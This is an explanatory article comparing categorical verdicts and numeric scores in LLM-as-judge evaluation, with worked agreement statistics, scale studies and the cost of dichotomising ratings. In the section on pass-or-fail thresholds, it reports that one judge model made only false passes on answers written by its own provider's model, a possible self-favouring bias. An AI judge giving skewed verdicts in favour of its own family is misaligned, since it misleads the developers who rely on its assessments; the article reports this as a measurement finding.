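# Structured verdicts and free-form scoring in LLM-as-judge evaluation

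## What an LLM judge is asked to return

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to evaluate another system's output. It receives the output, usually with the question behind it and sometimes with a source text or a reference answer, and returns an assessment in the form the prompt requests. That form can be a single number for overall quality or a structured record, which holds a verdict for each of several criteria, along with explanations and labels for particular faults. A verdict is a choice from a fixed set of categories, such as pass, fail or cannot assess. A criterion is one quality that the judge assesses separately, such as faithfulness to a source; many software tools call it a metric. A rubric is the written set of criteria, with instructions for applying them. Free-form scoring means asking a judge for an overall number or opinion without fixed criteria or defined categories.

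Developers use these assessments to compare models, to catch faults before a release and, more recently, as a training signal.

### Why open-ended outputs need a judge

Ordinary code can grade an output when the right answer has a predictable form, for example by comparing a number with the expected one or running a test suite on a piece of software. These checks are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they also reject valid answers that take an unexpected form. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from January 2026, describes a case from the benchmark CORE-Bench in which a rigid check penalised the answer 96.12 because the stored answer was 96.124991….

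Code is much less able to score summaries, advice and conversation, because two good answers may share few phrases. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the overlap in wording between an output and a reference text. *G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) compared several such measures with human ratings of news summaries on four qualities, using a rank correlation on which 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relation. The average correlation across the four qualities was 0.165 for one version of ROUGE and 0.514 for a judge running on OpenAI's GPT-4. Overlap measures also require a reference text, which most open-ended questions don't have.

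People can grade such outputs, but doing so is slow and expensive. An LLM judge is a cheaper substitute, and its value depends on how closely its judgments match theirs.

### The scores of 2023

Two papers from 2023 did much to popularise numeric scoring by LLM judges. The better-known format comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics and role-play. For single answers, the judge was instructed to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, write a short explanation, and then rate the answer from 1 to 10. The prompt did not define the difference between a 6 and a 7. A model's MT-Bench score was the average of its 160 ratings, one for each turn. GPT-4 scored 8.99, GPT-3.5 scored 7.94, and LLaMA-13B,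 a base model not trained as an assistant, scored 2.61.

Zheng and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with 58 human labellers, mostly graduate students. They converted GPT-4's ratings into preferences by treating the higher-rated answer as the winner. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human choice in 85% of first-turn comparisons, while two humans agreed with each other in 81%. With ties included, the figures were 60% and 63%. This is good evidence that the ratings could order two answers about as well as a person could, but it doesn't show that a 7 marked any particular level of quality, because the labellers chose between answers and did not score them. The researchers also acknowledged that they had combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into one number, and suggested that later work separate them.

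G-Eval, posted a little earlier, in March 2023, asked for something different. Liu and colleagues had the judge rate one criterion at a time. For summaries these were coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, and the coherence prompt used a scale from 1 to 5. The prompt defined the criterion and listed evaluation steps, which the model itself had written beforehand from the task description. The form at the end requested scores only, with no explanation. Then came a calculation. For possible scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the final score was

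score = Σ *p*(*sᵢ*) × *sᵢ*

where *p*(*sᵢ*) is the probability that the model assigns to each score. If the model puts 60% on a 3 and 40% on a 4, the result is 3.4. GPT-4 did not expose those probabilities at the time, so the researchers sampled each rating 20 times and used the frequencies instead.

### A worked example

Suppose a source text reads "Take 5 mg twice daily for seven days, with food." A system uses it to answer a patient's question and writes "Take 5 mg twice daily for ten days, and avoid alcohol."

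A free-form judge might return "7 out of 10, mostly accurate". A structured record for the same answer might look like this:

| Criterion | Verdict | Explanation | Issue labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Fail | The answer gives ten days where the source gives seven. The source has no instruction about alcohol. | Contradicted: "ten days". Unsupported: "avoid alcohol" |
| Completeness | Fail | The answer omits the instruction to take the medicine with food. | Missing: "with food" |

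An issue label names what is wrong with an answer, using a category from a fixed list. "Contradicted" means the source conflicts with a claim in the answer. "Unsupported" means nothing in the source supports the claim, though it may still be true. Avoiding alcohol, for example, could be sound advice even if the source gives no basis for it. "Missing" means the answer left out content from the source that it should have included. A judge can find these faults in several ways, some of which start by splitting the answer into separate claims.

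A pharmacist given only the score of 7 would have to reread both texts to discover that the patient will take the medicine for three days too long. The record identifies the error. But neither of its rows shows that the dose and frequency are right, and an answer that names the wrong drug could receive the same two fails.

### Four separate choices

The two results above differ in four ways at once, and a designer can settle each of them independently.

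1. The judge can return a number or a category.
2. It can give one overall judgment or judge several criteria.
3. It can explain its judgment or leave it bare.
4. It can attach issue labels or omit them.

These choices allow sixteen combinations, and widely used formats mix them. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes an open-source framework of the same name that is close to the structured end. For a yes-or-no criterion, its judge returns a record with two fields. The first is a verdict of met, unmet or cannot assess, and the second is an explanation of one or two sentences that should cite text from the output being judged. The framework calls the judge separately for each criterion.

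| Format | Number or category | Scope | Explanation | Issue labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, single answer | Number, 1 to 10 | Overall | Yes | No |
| Zheng and colleagues, two answers compared | Category: first, second or tie | Overall | Yes | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Number, 1 to 5, then averaged | One criterion at a time | No | No |
| Rao and Callison-Burch, yes-or-no criterion | Category: met, unmet or cannot assess | One criterion at a time | Yes | No |
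| Medication record | Category: pass or fail | Two criteria | Yes | Yes |

Discussions of judges often conflate these choices. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the use of rubrics, classifies MT-Bench as holistic, meaning that it gives one overall judgment, and G-Eval as analytic, meaning that it scores separate qualities separately. It calls rubrics atomic when they reduce every criterion to a yes-or-no question. Yet it later uses G-Eval to illustrate the limits of holistic scoring, on the grounds that a single number carries no rationale. This objection concerns the missing explanation, which could be added to each G-Eval score in a sentence without changing the scale or the criteria.

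A format can be structured in some respects and not in others, as a scale from 1 to 5 shows. On a completeness scale for the medication task, 5 might mean that the answer covers every instruction in the source, 3 that it covers the dose and frequency but omits something else, and 1 that it omits the dose or the frequency. The example answer would receive a 3. This scale has a fixed criterion and defined levels, so two judges who disagree can check the answer against the wording. But it has no explanation or issue labels, so a reader who sees only the 3 cannot tell which instruction the answer omitted.

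A number on such a scale is also close to being a category. Rao and Callison-Burch treat it as one. Their judge chooses among ordered options such as "unclear", "somewhat clear" and "very clear", and the software then converts the choice to 0, 0.5 or 1. They urge rubric writers to define levels by what a reader can observe, such as whether a response cites at least three peer-reviewed sources, and to avoid terms like "excellent research". G-Eval's coherence scale only partly met this standard, since it defined coherence but specified only that 1 was the lowest level and 5 the highest.

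When an evaluation with categories, criteria and explanations outperforms one that returns only a score, the categories may have contributed little. The improvement could come from the explanations, the separation of criteria or clearer wording. To identify the cause, an experiment has to vary one of these choices while keeping the others fixed.

### Checking a judge against people

Whatever the format, evaluators need to know how often the judge is right. The usual method is to collect human reference labels, which are human judgments of the same items, and to count agreements and disagreements. For a pass-or-fail verdict the counts fill a table with two rows and two columns. The following numbers come from a worked example that Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, give for 100 items:

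| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans pass | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Humans fail | 20 | 30 | 50 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly good outputs that the judge passes, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of truly bad outputs that the judge fails, here 30 of 50, or 60%. This judge is lenient, passing 60 items where humans pass 50. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the same two quantities to show that a judge's raw pass rate is generally a biased estimate of the true one. For an issue label such as "contradicted", sensitivity is the share of real contradictions that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of contradiction-free outputs that it leaves unflagged.

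The judge and the humans agree on 70 of the 100 items, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. The judge passes 60% of items and the humans pass 50%, so they would agree half the time if they chose independently. The observed 70% is 20 points above that, out of a possible 50, so kappa is 0.4. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

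Kappa's adjustment for chance agreement matters most when one verdict is rare. In a second example from Rao and Callison-Burch, humans pass only 10 of 100 outputs. A judge that passes five of those ten and fails everything else agrees with the humans 95% of the time, but its sensitivity is only 50% and its kappa is about 0.64. A judge that fails every output would agree with the humans 90% of the time and have a kappa of 0.

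Such a table has no cell for abstention, when the judge reports that it cannot assess a criterion from the information it has, so evaluators must decide whether to drop those items, count them as fails or add a third category. The human labels are also uncertain, as the 81% agreement between humans on MT-Bench shows.

These figures also depend on which items were sampled, and a confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range. A 95% interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repeated samples. For the lenient judge above, the standard approximation gives roughly 61% to 79% for its agreement with humans, and 69% to 91% for its sensitivity, which is based on only 50 items. Besides the choice of test items, the sample of human-labelled items and repeated runs of the same judge add variation, so *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*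 (2026) recommends that evaluators specify which sources an interval covers.

### The case for structure and the case for numbers

Supporters of structured records argue mainly that they help diagnose failures. Rao and Callison-Burch contend that separate criteria make the judgment of one quality less likely to affect the judgment of another, as when fluent prose earns credit for accuracy. Separate verdicts also let evaluators measure the judge's reliability on each criterion and find, for example, that it is dependable on faithfulness but poor on completeness. Developers can also see which criterion failed and therefore what to fix.

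One argument for numeric scores is that quality often comes in degrees. Liu and colleagues adopted fractional scores because whole numbers produced many ties and hid small differences between texts. Anthropic recommends a separate judge for each dimension of a task, but it also recommends partial credit. For example, a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund has done better than one that fails at the first step. Pakzad (2026), in *Categorical LLM-as-a-Judge Scores*, announced category verdicts for the evaluation tool Langfuse and recommended them for sorting and routing, while keeping numbers for helpfulness, completeness and faithfulness. Completeness and faithfulness are the criteria in the medication record. An answer that prescribed seventy days of treatment would get the same failing verdict on faithfulness as the ten-day answer,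 but it could get a lower numeric score.

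## Numeric scores compared with categorical verdicts

Pakzad advises keeping numeric scores for completeness and faithfulness, but many engineers who build evaluations recommend a pass or fail for both criteria and regard a scale from 1 to 5 as a source of noise. Their reasons come mostly from working with human annotators, and experiments from 2025 and 2026 bear on some of those reasons.

### The practitioners' case for pass or fail

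hamel.dev's *AI Evals* is a long set of questions and answers that Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar compiled while teaching a course on evaluating AI products. Husain warns at the start that the recommendations are opinions about what works in most cases, not universal truths. On a scale from 1 to 5, Husain argues, annotators disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4, waste time debating it, and often pick a middle value to avoid a hard decision. With only pass and fail available, they have to decide what counts as bad. Husain also holds that a scale needs a larger sample to reveal a difference between systems, although reducing a graded measure to two categories usually discards information and so has the opposite effect.

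Husain proposes tracking gradual improvement by splitting a quality into smaller pass-or-fail checks. For example, an accuracy score of 4 becomes "four of five expected facts included," so the reader knows what the 4 means.

Yan (2025), in *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps*, reasons that if annotators with a detailed rubric can't label consistently on a scale, an LLM judge will struggle too. Yan adds that managers ask for scores so that they can move the pass mark later, but in Yan's experience none of them has ever moved it. They end up asking for a recommended threshold so that they can report a pass rate.

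The vendor Arize published tests of numeric scoring in 2024. Evan Jolley and a co-author took a correctly spelled passage, misspelled a known share of its words, and had three models score the corruption from 0 to 10, where 3 meant 30% of words and 8 meant 80%. GPT-4's median score was 10 for every passage with at least 10% of its words misspelled. Anthropic's Claude sometimes gave a passage a score between 1 and 4 when the correct score was 8. In a second test, on the share of sentences expressing sadness, GPT-4 gave a 10 to everything above 30%. Jolley advised against using numeric scores this way. Arize's product documentation page *evaluation types* recommends categories for production systems but says that a yes-or-no result cannot capture nuance.

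These experiments are weak evidence for categorical verdicts. The prompt tied every score to a percentage, so vague scale points can't explain the failures. It asked the models to estimate a proportion, which a short program can compute exactly. The test had no categorical version for comparison, and all three models are long obsolete.

GPT-4's errors don't fit the claim about middle values either, since its scores jumped to the top of the scale. But *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which LLM evaluators avoided extreme ratings. It also examines this tendency in clinical scoring, where an error at the end of a scale can change a screening decision. Whether a judge's scores cluster in the middle or at the ends therefore seems to depend on the model and the task.

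Without a middle value, an annotator who would have given a 3 because they were unsure has to choose pass or fail, and the record no longer shows their uncertainty. An abstention option helps only partly, because it covers cases where information is missing, not borderline cases where the annotator has all the information.

### Changing the range of a scale

If scores expressed a stable internal judgment, they would be roughly equivalent across scales, with an 8 out of 10 becoming a 4 out of 5. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having twelve graduate students and six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each score the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items came in equal numbers from six benchmarks covering sentence similarity, toxicity, moral choices, truthfulness, summaries and the open-ended questions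 of MT-Bench.

For each item the researchers averaged the twelve human scores and the six model scores, and then compared the two averages using an intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. With two sets of scores for *n* items, the version they used is

ICC = (*I* − *E*) / (*I* + *E* + (2/*n*)(*R* − *E*))

where *I* measures the variation between items, *R* the variation between the two sets' overall averages, and *E* the variation left over. Unlike an ordinary correlation, this penalises a judge that is consistently too generous. Suppose people score four items 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a judge scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The ordinary correlation is a perfect 1. But *I* is 3.33, *R* is 2 and *E* is 0, so the ICC is 3.33/4.33, or 0.77.

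| Scale | Agreement between people and models (ICC) | Average gap, as a share of the range | Agreement among people (ICC) | Agreement among models (ICC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 11.1% | 0.957 | 0.944 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 12.2% | 0.941 | 0.950 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 11.5% | 0.953 | 0.947 |

The 0-to-5 scale did best and the 0-to-10 scale worst, but raters could use fractions on all three scales. A student could give 3.7 out of 5, which is as fine a distinction as 74 out of 100. The result is therefore not evidence for coarse scales. The study compares numeric ranges, not categories with numbers or few levels with many.

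The differences between the scales are also small, with the average gap between people and models varying by about one percentage point of the range. Part of the weakness of the 0-to-10 scale seems to come from the people. The models agreed with one another slightly better on that scale than on the others, but agreement among the six male students fell from 0.904 on the 0-to-5 scale to 0.836 on the 0-to-10 scale, while agreement among the six women stayed at about 0.93. The men's agreement with the models fell from 0.839 to 0.751, and the women's only from 0.831 to 0.805. The scales might well rank differently with another dozen raters.

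Which scale did best also depended on the task. The 0-to-10 scale did best on the MT-Bench questions (0.570, compared with 0.517 for the 0-to-5 scale), and the 0-to-100 scale did best on sentence similarity. For Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, agreement with people was highest on the 0-to-100 scale. Agreement varied more between judges than between scales. On the 0-to-5 scale, agreement with the human average ranged from 0.596 for the Mistral model to 0.816 for GPT-4o.

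Li and colleagues also measured how consistent each model's scores were across the three scales, after converting them to a common range. The average ICC was about 0.95 on sentence similarity, toxicity and moral choices, but 0.74 on MT-Bench, where the Mistral model's was only 0.48. The models ran at a setting that makes their answers vary from run to run, so some of this inconsistency may not come from the scale. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) separates the two causes by reversing a scale, so that the number that meant "best" now means "worst". It converts the results back, then compares the disagreement between the original and reversed scales with the disagreement between repeated judgments on an unchanged scale. It counts only the disagreement beyond the repeat level as sensitivity to the numbers.

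More capable judges appear to be less sensitive to changes in the granularity of the scale. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found this in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, which compared eight judges from two model families on LLMBar, a benchmark of deliberately misleading comparisons.

### Fine and coarse scales with newer judges

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, ran a larger comparison with ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The models rated 501 sentences for sentiment and 521 for toxicity. On a scale of 1 to 7, ten people had rated each sentiment sentence and fifteen had rated each toxicity sentence. The researchers tested four scales (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 with decimals, and 0 to 100) and three prompts, which ranged from a bare instruction to a long guide with worked examples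 and a definition for each anchor point. The ten models, four scales and three prompts made 120 judge designs each for sentiment and toxicity. The researchers converted every score to the 1-to-7 range.

The two finer scales did slightly better. Their average error per sentence was 0.44 points, against 0.55 for the two coarser ones, and their average bias, the overall tendency to rate too high or too low, was 0.08 points against 0.15. This counts against the view that judges can't handle fine distinctions, but two features of the comparison favour the finer scales. First, the human reference was an average that often fell between whole numbers, so rounding alone would produce an error of about a quarter of a point. Second, one of the two coarse scales had a problem unrelated to coarseness.

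That scale ran from −3 to 3. Like the scale from 1 to 7, it had seven points, but judges using it rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average. Vaugrante and Hagendorff think the likely reason is that a zero in the centre suggests "neutral", when in this task it must mean "moderately toxic". With the model and prompt fixed, changing the scale could shift the measured bias by as much as 0.93 points, or 15.5% of the range. The average shift was 0.19 points for toxicity, or 0.07 with the −3 to 3 scale excluded, and 0.06 for sentiment, where a neutral zero makes sense.

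Longer prompts reduced the problem by defining what the scores should mean. On toxicity, they raised agreement with the human ratings from 0.910 to 0.941 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that can handle numeric ratings. The researchers attribute most of that gain to the centred scale. On sentiment, the extra detail changed almost nothing. Practitioners are therefore partly right to complain about undefined points, but defining the points can fix this without replacing the scale.

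The human ratings are also relevant to Husain's claim that annotators can't use scales consistently. Agreement among the annotators, measured by the same alpha, was 0.86 for sentiment and 0.68 for toxicity. This suggests that ordinary annotators can use a seven-point scale quite consistently for sentiment, but less so for toxicity.

The choice of scale also affected which judge ranked best. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked in the top three for sentiment on both seven-point scales, but between eighth and tenth on the scale from 0 to 100. A judge selected on one scale may therefore be the wrong choice for use on another.

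### High accuracy and different thresholds

In the same study's pass-or-fail task, Vaugrante and Hagendorff had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer 600 difficult questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. They gave each judge the question, Gemini's answer and the correct answer, and the judge returned only "correct" or "incorrect". For this task they tested 60 designs, combining the ten models with three levels of prompt detail and two levels of reasoning effort.

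Average accuracy was 96.5%, and no design fell below 92.7%. The judges differed more in the kind of mistake they made. The researchers define leniency as the share of a judge's errors that are false passes. It fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest. A judge with 96.5% accuracy makes about 21 errors in 600 items, so roughly 17 would be false passes with the shortest prompt and 11 with the longest. Switching models changed leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points. On the 124 items where nearly all designs agreed, three OpenAI models made only false fails and Gemini 3.7 Flash made only false passes. The researchers suggest that Gemini may have favoured its own provider's work, since a Google model had written the answers.

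A pass-or-fail format requires every judge to apply a threshold but does not ensure that they all apply the same one. Two judges can also be equally accurate when one makes only false passes and the other makes only false fails, and for a release check the first is much worse.

The 96.5% accuracy figure should be discounted somewhat because the judges helped set the reference labels. Where at least 90% of the 60 designs agreed, their majority verdict became the correct label, which settled 553 of the 600 items. A person decided the other 47. The designs were unanimous on 429 items, so all of them scored 100% there by construction, and any mistake they shared counted as correct. Average accuracy could not have fallen below about 90%, even if the majority had been wrong on every item that a person decided. The labels may still be mostly right, since each judge had the correct answer in front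 of it, but the figure measures agreement with the group of judges more than agreement with an independent authority.

The study also cannot show whether categorical verdicts work better than numeric scores. It used scores for sentiment and toxicity and a pass-or-fail verdict for exam answers, and these tasks differ in much more than format.

### How merging categories raises agreement

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct comparison. It is a benchmark for AI systems that search the web and write long reports, with 101 tasks and 2,593 criteria written by human experts. Three LLM judges and nine human annotators assessed 303 reports, marking each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Agreement between people and judges was between 0.53 and 0.57 with these three categories, depending on the judge and the system that wrote the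 report. When agreement was recalculated with two categories, it was between 0.72 and 0.76. Sharma and colleagues concluded that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell good reports from bad.

But the researchers produced the two-category results by relabelling every "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", and no judge answered a yes-or-no question. The judges' answers were the same in both calculations, so the increase can't mean that they judged better.

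An invented example with 100 verdicts shows where such an increase comes from.

| | Judge: satisfied | Judge: partial | Judge: not satisfied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans: satisfied | 40 | 8 | 2 | 50 |
| Humans: partial | 8 | 6 | 6 | 20 |
| Humans: not satisfied | 2 | 8 | 20 | 30 |

The judge and the humans agree on 66 verdicts, or 80 after "partial" is merged with "not satisfied". In the 14 additional cases, one side chose "partial" and the other "not satisfied", a difference that the merged categories no longer record.

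*ResearchRubrics* measured agreement with macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each category. A category's F1 is twice the number of verdicts on which the judge and the humans both chose it, divided by the sum of the judge's and the humans' totals for that category. In the example, F1 is 0.80 for "satisfied", 0.29 for "partial" and 0.69 for "not satisfied", which average 0.59. The merger removes "partial", the category with the lowest F1, from the average. Both remaining categories then have an F1 of 0.80, so the average rises 21 points to 0.80, although the F1 for "satisfied" is unchanged.

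Correcting for chance agreement doesn't solve this. Cohen's kappa also rises in the example, from 0.45 to 0.60, because it counts a confusion between neighbouring categories as seriously as one between opposite ends. A weighted kappa that counts a one-step disagreement as half as serious as a two-step one gives 0.58 for the original three categories, so by that measure those verdicts were nearly as reliable as the ones that scored 0.60.

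The low three-category figures in *ResearchRubrics* still suggest that people and judges did not share an understanding of "partially satisfied", which fits the practitioners' complaint about vague middle levels. Testing the practitioners' remedy would require asking both people and judges the yes-or-no question from the start. Some annotators would then answer yes for a partial success, which the relabelling did not allow.

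Partial credit did not change the ranking of the systems. Google's Gemini research agent scored 67.7% with it and 61.5% without, OpenAI's scored 66.4% and 59.7%, and Perplexity's scored 56.6% and 48.7%. This is a weak test, since there were only three systems and one was well behind the others. Changing the wording of the criteria could affect the verdicts themselves. Adding short examples to each criterion raised agreement by 1 to 4 points, and having a language model expand the criteria lowered it by 15 to 22 points.

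### Where a threshold has a meaning

A pass-or-fail verdict suits a criterion whose threshold doesn't depend on the judge. If a medication source gives seven days and the answer gives ten, the answer is unfaithful, and an annotator can fail it without deciding how unfaithful it is. Yan recommends pass-or-fail verdicts for such objective criteria, such as whether a summary is faithful to its source or whether a reply contains a refusal.

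A middle level can have an equally clear threshold. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that assess an AI agent's calls to software tools, and used a program to supply the reference scores. The program scores a call's arguments 1 if they match the expected ones exactly, 0.5 if they include all the expected ones plus extras, and 0 if any expected one is missing. A rubric that uses "partially satisfied" has to say which part is enough, because the label alone doesn't give annotators a threshold they can check.

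Completeness varies by degree, but an evaluator can often measure it by counting. The source in the medication example has four instructions: the dose, the frequency, the duration and taking the medicine with food. If the answer conveys two of them correctly, four pass-or-fail checks record two out of four, which distinguishes it from an answer that gets only one right and shows which instructions went wrong. Husain's proposal works well here, but less well for tone or toxicity, where a sentence can become steadily harsher without any separate fact to check.

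For qualities like those, the evidence from 2026 gives no reason to avoid numbers. Current judges came close to average human ratings on several scales, and the worst results came from a scale whose zero suggested the wrong meaning. The prompt should define what each point on the scale means, and an evaluator who compares two systems should use the same scale and judge for both. If the aim is only to learn which of two outputs is better, Yan recommends asking for a win, a loss or a tie. The judge should see each pair in both orders, and a preference that reverses with the order counts as a tie.

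Some graded qualities eventually need a cut-off, such as when a company must decide which messages are too toxic to send. The evaluator can keep the ratings and choose the cut-off by comparing them with human decisions on the same messages. The evaluator needs to repeat the comparison after switching judges or lengthening the prompt, because either change can shift the scores or the balance between false passes and false fails.

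## What a categorical verdict leaves out

Reducing ratings to pass/fail verdicts discards evidence about small differences between systems. With a pass mark of 70 out of 100, answers that score 71 and 98 both pass, while one that scores 69 fails. If a developer improves a system so that its typical answer moves from 75 to 90, most of that improvement doesn't show up in the pass rate. An evaluator who sees only verdicts therefore needs more test items to detect the same change than one who has the ratings.

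### The cost in test items

Suppose the scores of two systems are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the better system's average is higher by a small amount *d*. The evaluator can compare the two averages, or pass every answer that scores above a cut-off *c* and compare pass rates. Φ(*c*) is the share of scores below the cut-off, and φ(*c*) is the height of the normal curve at the cut-off.

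Raising the average by *d* pushes a slice of answers across the cut-off, and the size of that slice is about φ(*c*) × *d*. This is the difference in pass rates. A single score has a variance of 1, and a single verdict has a variance of Φ(*c*)(1 − Φ(*c*)). How easily a comparison detects a difference depends on the squared difference divided by the variance. That is *d*² for scores and φ(*c*)²*d*² / [Φ(*c*)(1 − Φ(*c*))] for verdicts. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives the efficiency of verdicts relative to scores:

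efficiency = φ(*c*)² / [Φ(*c*)(1 − Φ(*c*))]

With the cut-off at the median, φ(*c*) is 0.399 and Φ(*c*) is 0.5, so the efficiency is 0.159/0.25, or 0.637. About 157 verdicts then give as much information as 100 scores. The number of verdicts needed rises as the cut-off moves away from the median in either direction.

| Pass rate | Efficiency | Verdicts needed to match 100 scores |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.637 | 157 |
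| 25% or 75% | 0.539 | 186 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.342 | 292 |
| 5% or 95% | 0.224 | 447 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.072 | 1,394 |

A mature product that passes 95% of its checks is near the end of this table that needs the largest samples. Snapinn and Jiang (2007), in *Responder analyses and the assessment of a clinically relevant treatment effect*, calculated sample sizes for clinical trials. To have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, a trial that compares averages needs 526 patients per group. A trial that compares pass rates needs 827 if the cut-off is midway between the two averages, 1,204 if it is one standard deviation above that midpoint, and 4,053 if it is two above. At that highest cut-off, only 2.9% of patients in one group and 1.8% in the other pass.

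### Evidence from psychology and medicine

Statisticians have criticised dichotomisation, the conversion of a numeric measure into two groups, for decades. Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, estimated that splitting one variable at its mean weakens a study as much as discarding 38% of its cases. MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002), in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, put the loss at about 36%. In their example, a study of 50 people has an 84% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.40 between two measures. Splitting one measure at its median lowers that chance to 63%, the same as in a study of 32 people that uses the original numbers.

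Splitting both measures weakens the correlation further. If both are normally distributed and the researcher splits each at its mean, a correlation of *r* becomes 2 arcsin(*r*)/π. The correlation of 0.40 falls to 0.26, and the chance of detecting it falls to 45%.

This formula matters when evaluators compare a judge's scores with human scores. If the two sets have a correlation of 0.80, converting both to pass or fail at the median lowers the correlation to 0.59. Cohen's kappa is also 0.59, because half the answers pass in each set. One report could therefore give a kappa of 0.59 and another a correlation of 0.80 for the same judge. The formula also affects comparisons of two systems on the same questions, because verdicts reflect the shared difficulty of a question less closely than scores do. If the two systems' scores have a correlation of 0.5 across questions, the evaluator needs about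 209 pairs of median-split verdicts, not 157, to match 100 pairs of scores.

The loss is easy to miss in a small pilot. MacCallum and colleagues drew 10,000 random samples of 50 cases from a population with a true correlation of 0.30. In 24% of the samples, splitting one variable into two categories raised the measured correlation by chance. A developer who tests both formats on 50 items and keeps the one that correlates better with human ratings could therefore choose the wrong one.

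A survey of actual trials supports the same conclusion, though less directly. *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information involved in dichotomisation* (Erik, 2026) describes a study of 21,435 randomised trials that Erik wrote with the statisticians Stephen Senn and Frank Harrell. Trials with a two-category outcome had larger samples on average than trials with a numeric one, but also larger standard errors and fewer statistically significant results. Erik, Senn and Harrell conclude that researchers enlarge their samples to compensate, but not by enough. But some of these outcomes were two-category by nature, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of applying a cut-off to a numeric outcome.

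A team that has to make a yes-or-no release decision can still measure in numbers until then. In the discussion under Erik's post, one commenter made a similar point about a track coach, who has to pick some runners and leave out others but doesn't replace the stopwatch with one that reads "fast" or "slow". The commenter was answering a common defence of cut-offs, that the final decision is binary anyway, since a doctor either treats the patient or doesn't.

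### What the calculation assumes

The formula's main assumption is that the numeric score is a sound measurement of quality. It compares a score with a cut-off applied to that same score, but an LLM judge asked for a pass or fail never produces a score first. If asking for a number adds random noise that asking for a pass or fail avoids, the advantage of scores shrinks. At a 50% pass rate, the advantage disappears when this noise raises the variance of the scores by 57%. At a pass rate of 10% or 90%, the noise would have to nearly triple the variance. Husain's claim that scales need larger samples could hold for a judge that noisy, but the practitioners offer no measurement of this noise.

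MacCallum and colleagues accept that discarding the finer information could be justified if it is only error around a quality that really has two states, or if discarding it brings a benefit that outweighs the loss. Some criteria come close to having two states. A summary either contradicts its source or doesn't, and the difference between a score of 82 and 85 on a faithful summary may carry no information. But contradictions differ in size, and a yes-or-no verdict omits that difference.

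Another assumption is that the two distributions have equal spread. When they don't, a pass rate can show a difference that the averages miss. A commenter on Erik's post described two groups with the same average but standard deviations of 1 and 2. With the cut-off half a unit below the average, 31% of the first group and 40% of the second fall below it. An AI system with the wider spread would give more very bad answers and more very good ones than a system with the narrower spread. Their averages would be the same, although a hospital might care mostly about the very bad answers. In such cases, Snapinn and Jiang recommend examining the whole distribution and trying several cut-offs, since any single one is usually arbitrary.

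### The information in a judge's probabilities

A judge's printed score is normally the one it considers most likely. The model assigns a probability to every possible score before printing, and G-Eval used these probabilities to calculate an average score. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) measured how much the average improves on the most likely score. They used four judges from 2024: GPT-4o and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each judge had to identify the better of two responses, either by scoring them from 1 to 9, separately or together, or by stating a preference. The correct choices came from MT-Bench and from RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 response pairs with a known winner. A correct choice earned one point and a tie earned half a point.

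The average beat the most likely answer in 92 of 120 comparisons. These covered the four judges, the three ways of asking, five sets of response pairs, and prompts with and without a request for an explanation. The results on RewardBench for separate scores without an explanation show where the gain came from:

| Judge | Accuracy with most likely score | Accuracy with average score | Share of pairs tied on most likely score | Accuracy of average score on those ties |
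|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 17% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 35% | 69% |

A tie counts as 50% accuracy, so using the average score instead of the most likely one gained GPT-4o 22 points on the 17% of pairs where the most likely scores tied. That adds about 3.7 points to overall accuracy, nearly all of the 4.0-point gap between the two methods. Where the most likely scores differed, the two methods were about equally accurate. The most likely score therefore lost accuracy mainly by tying responses that the judge's probabilities could separate.

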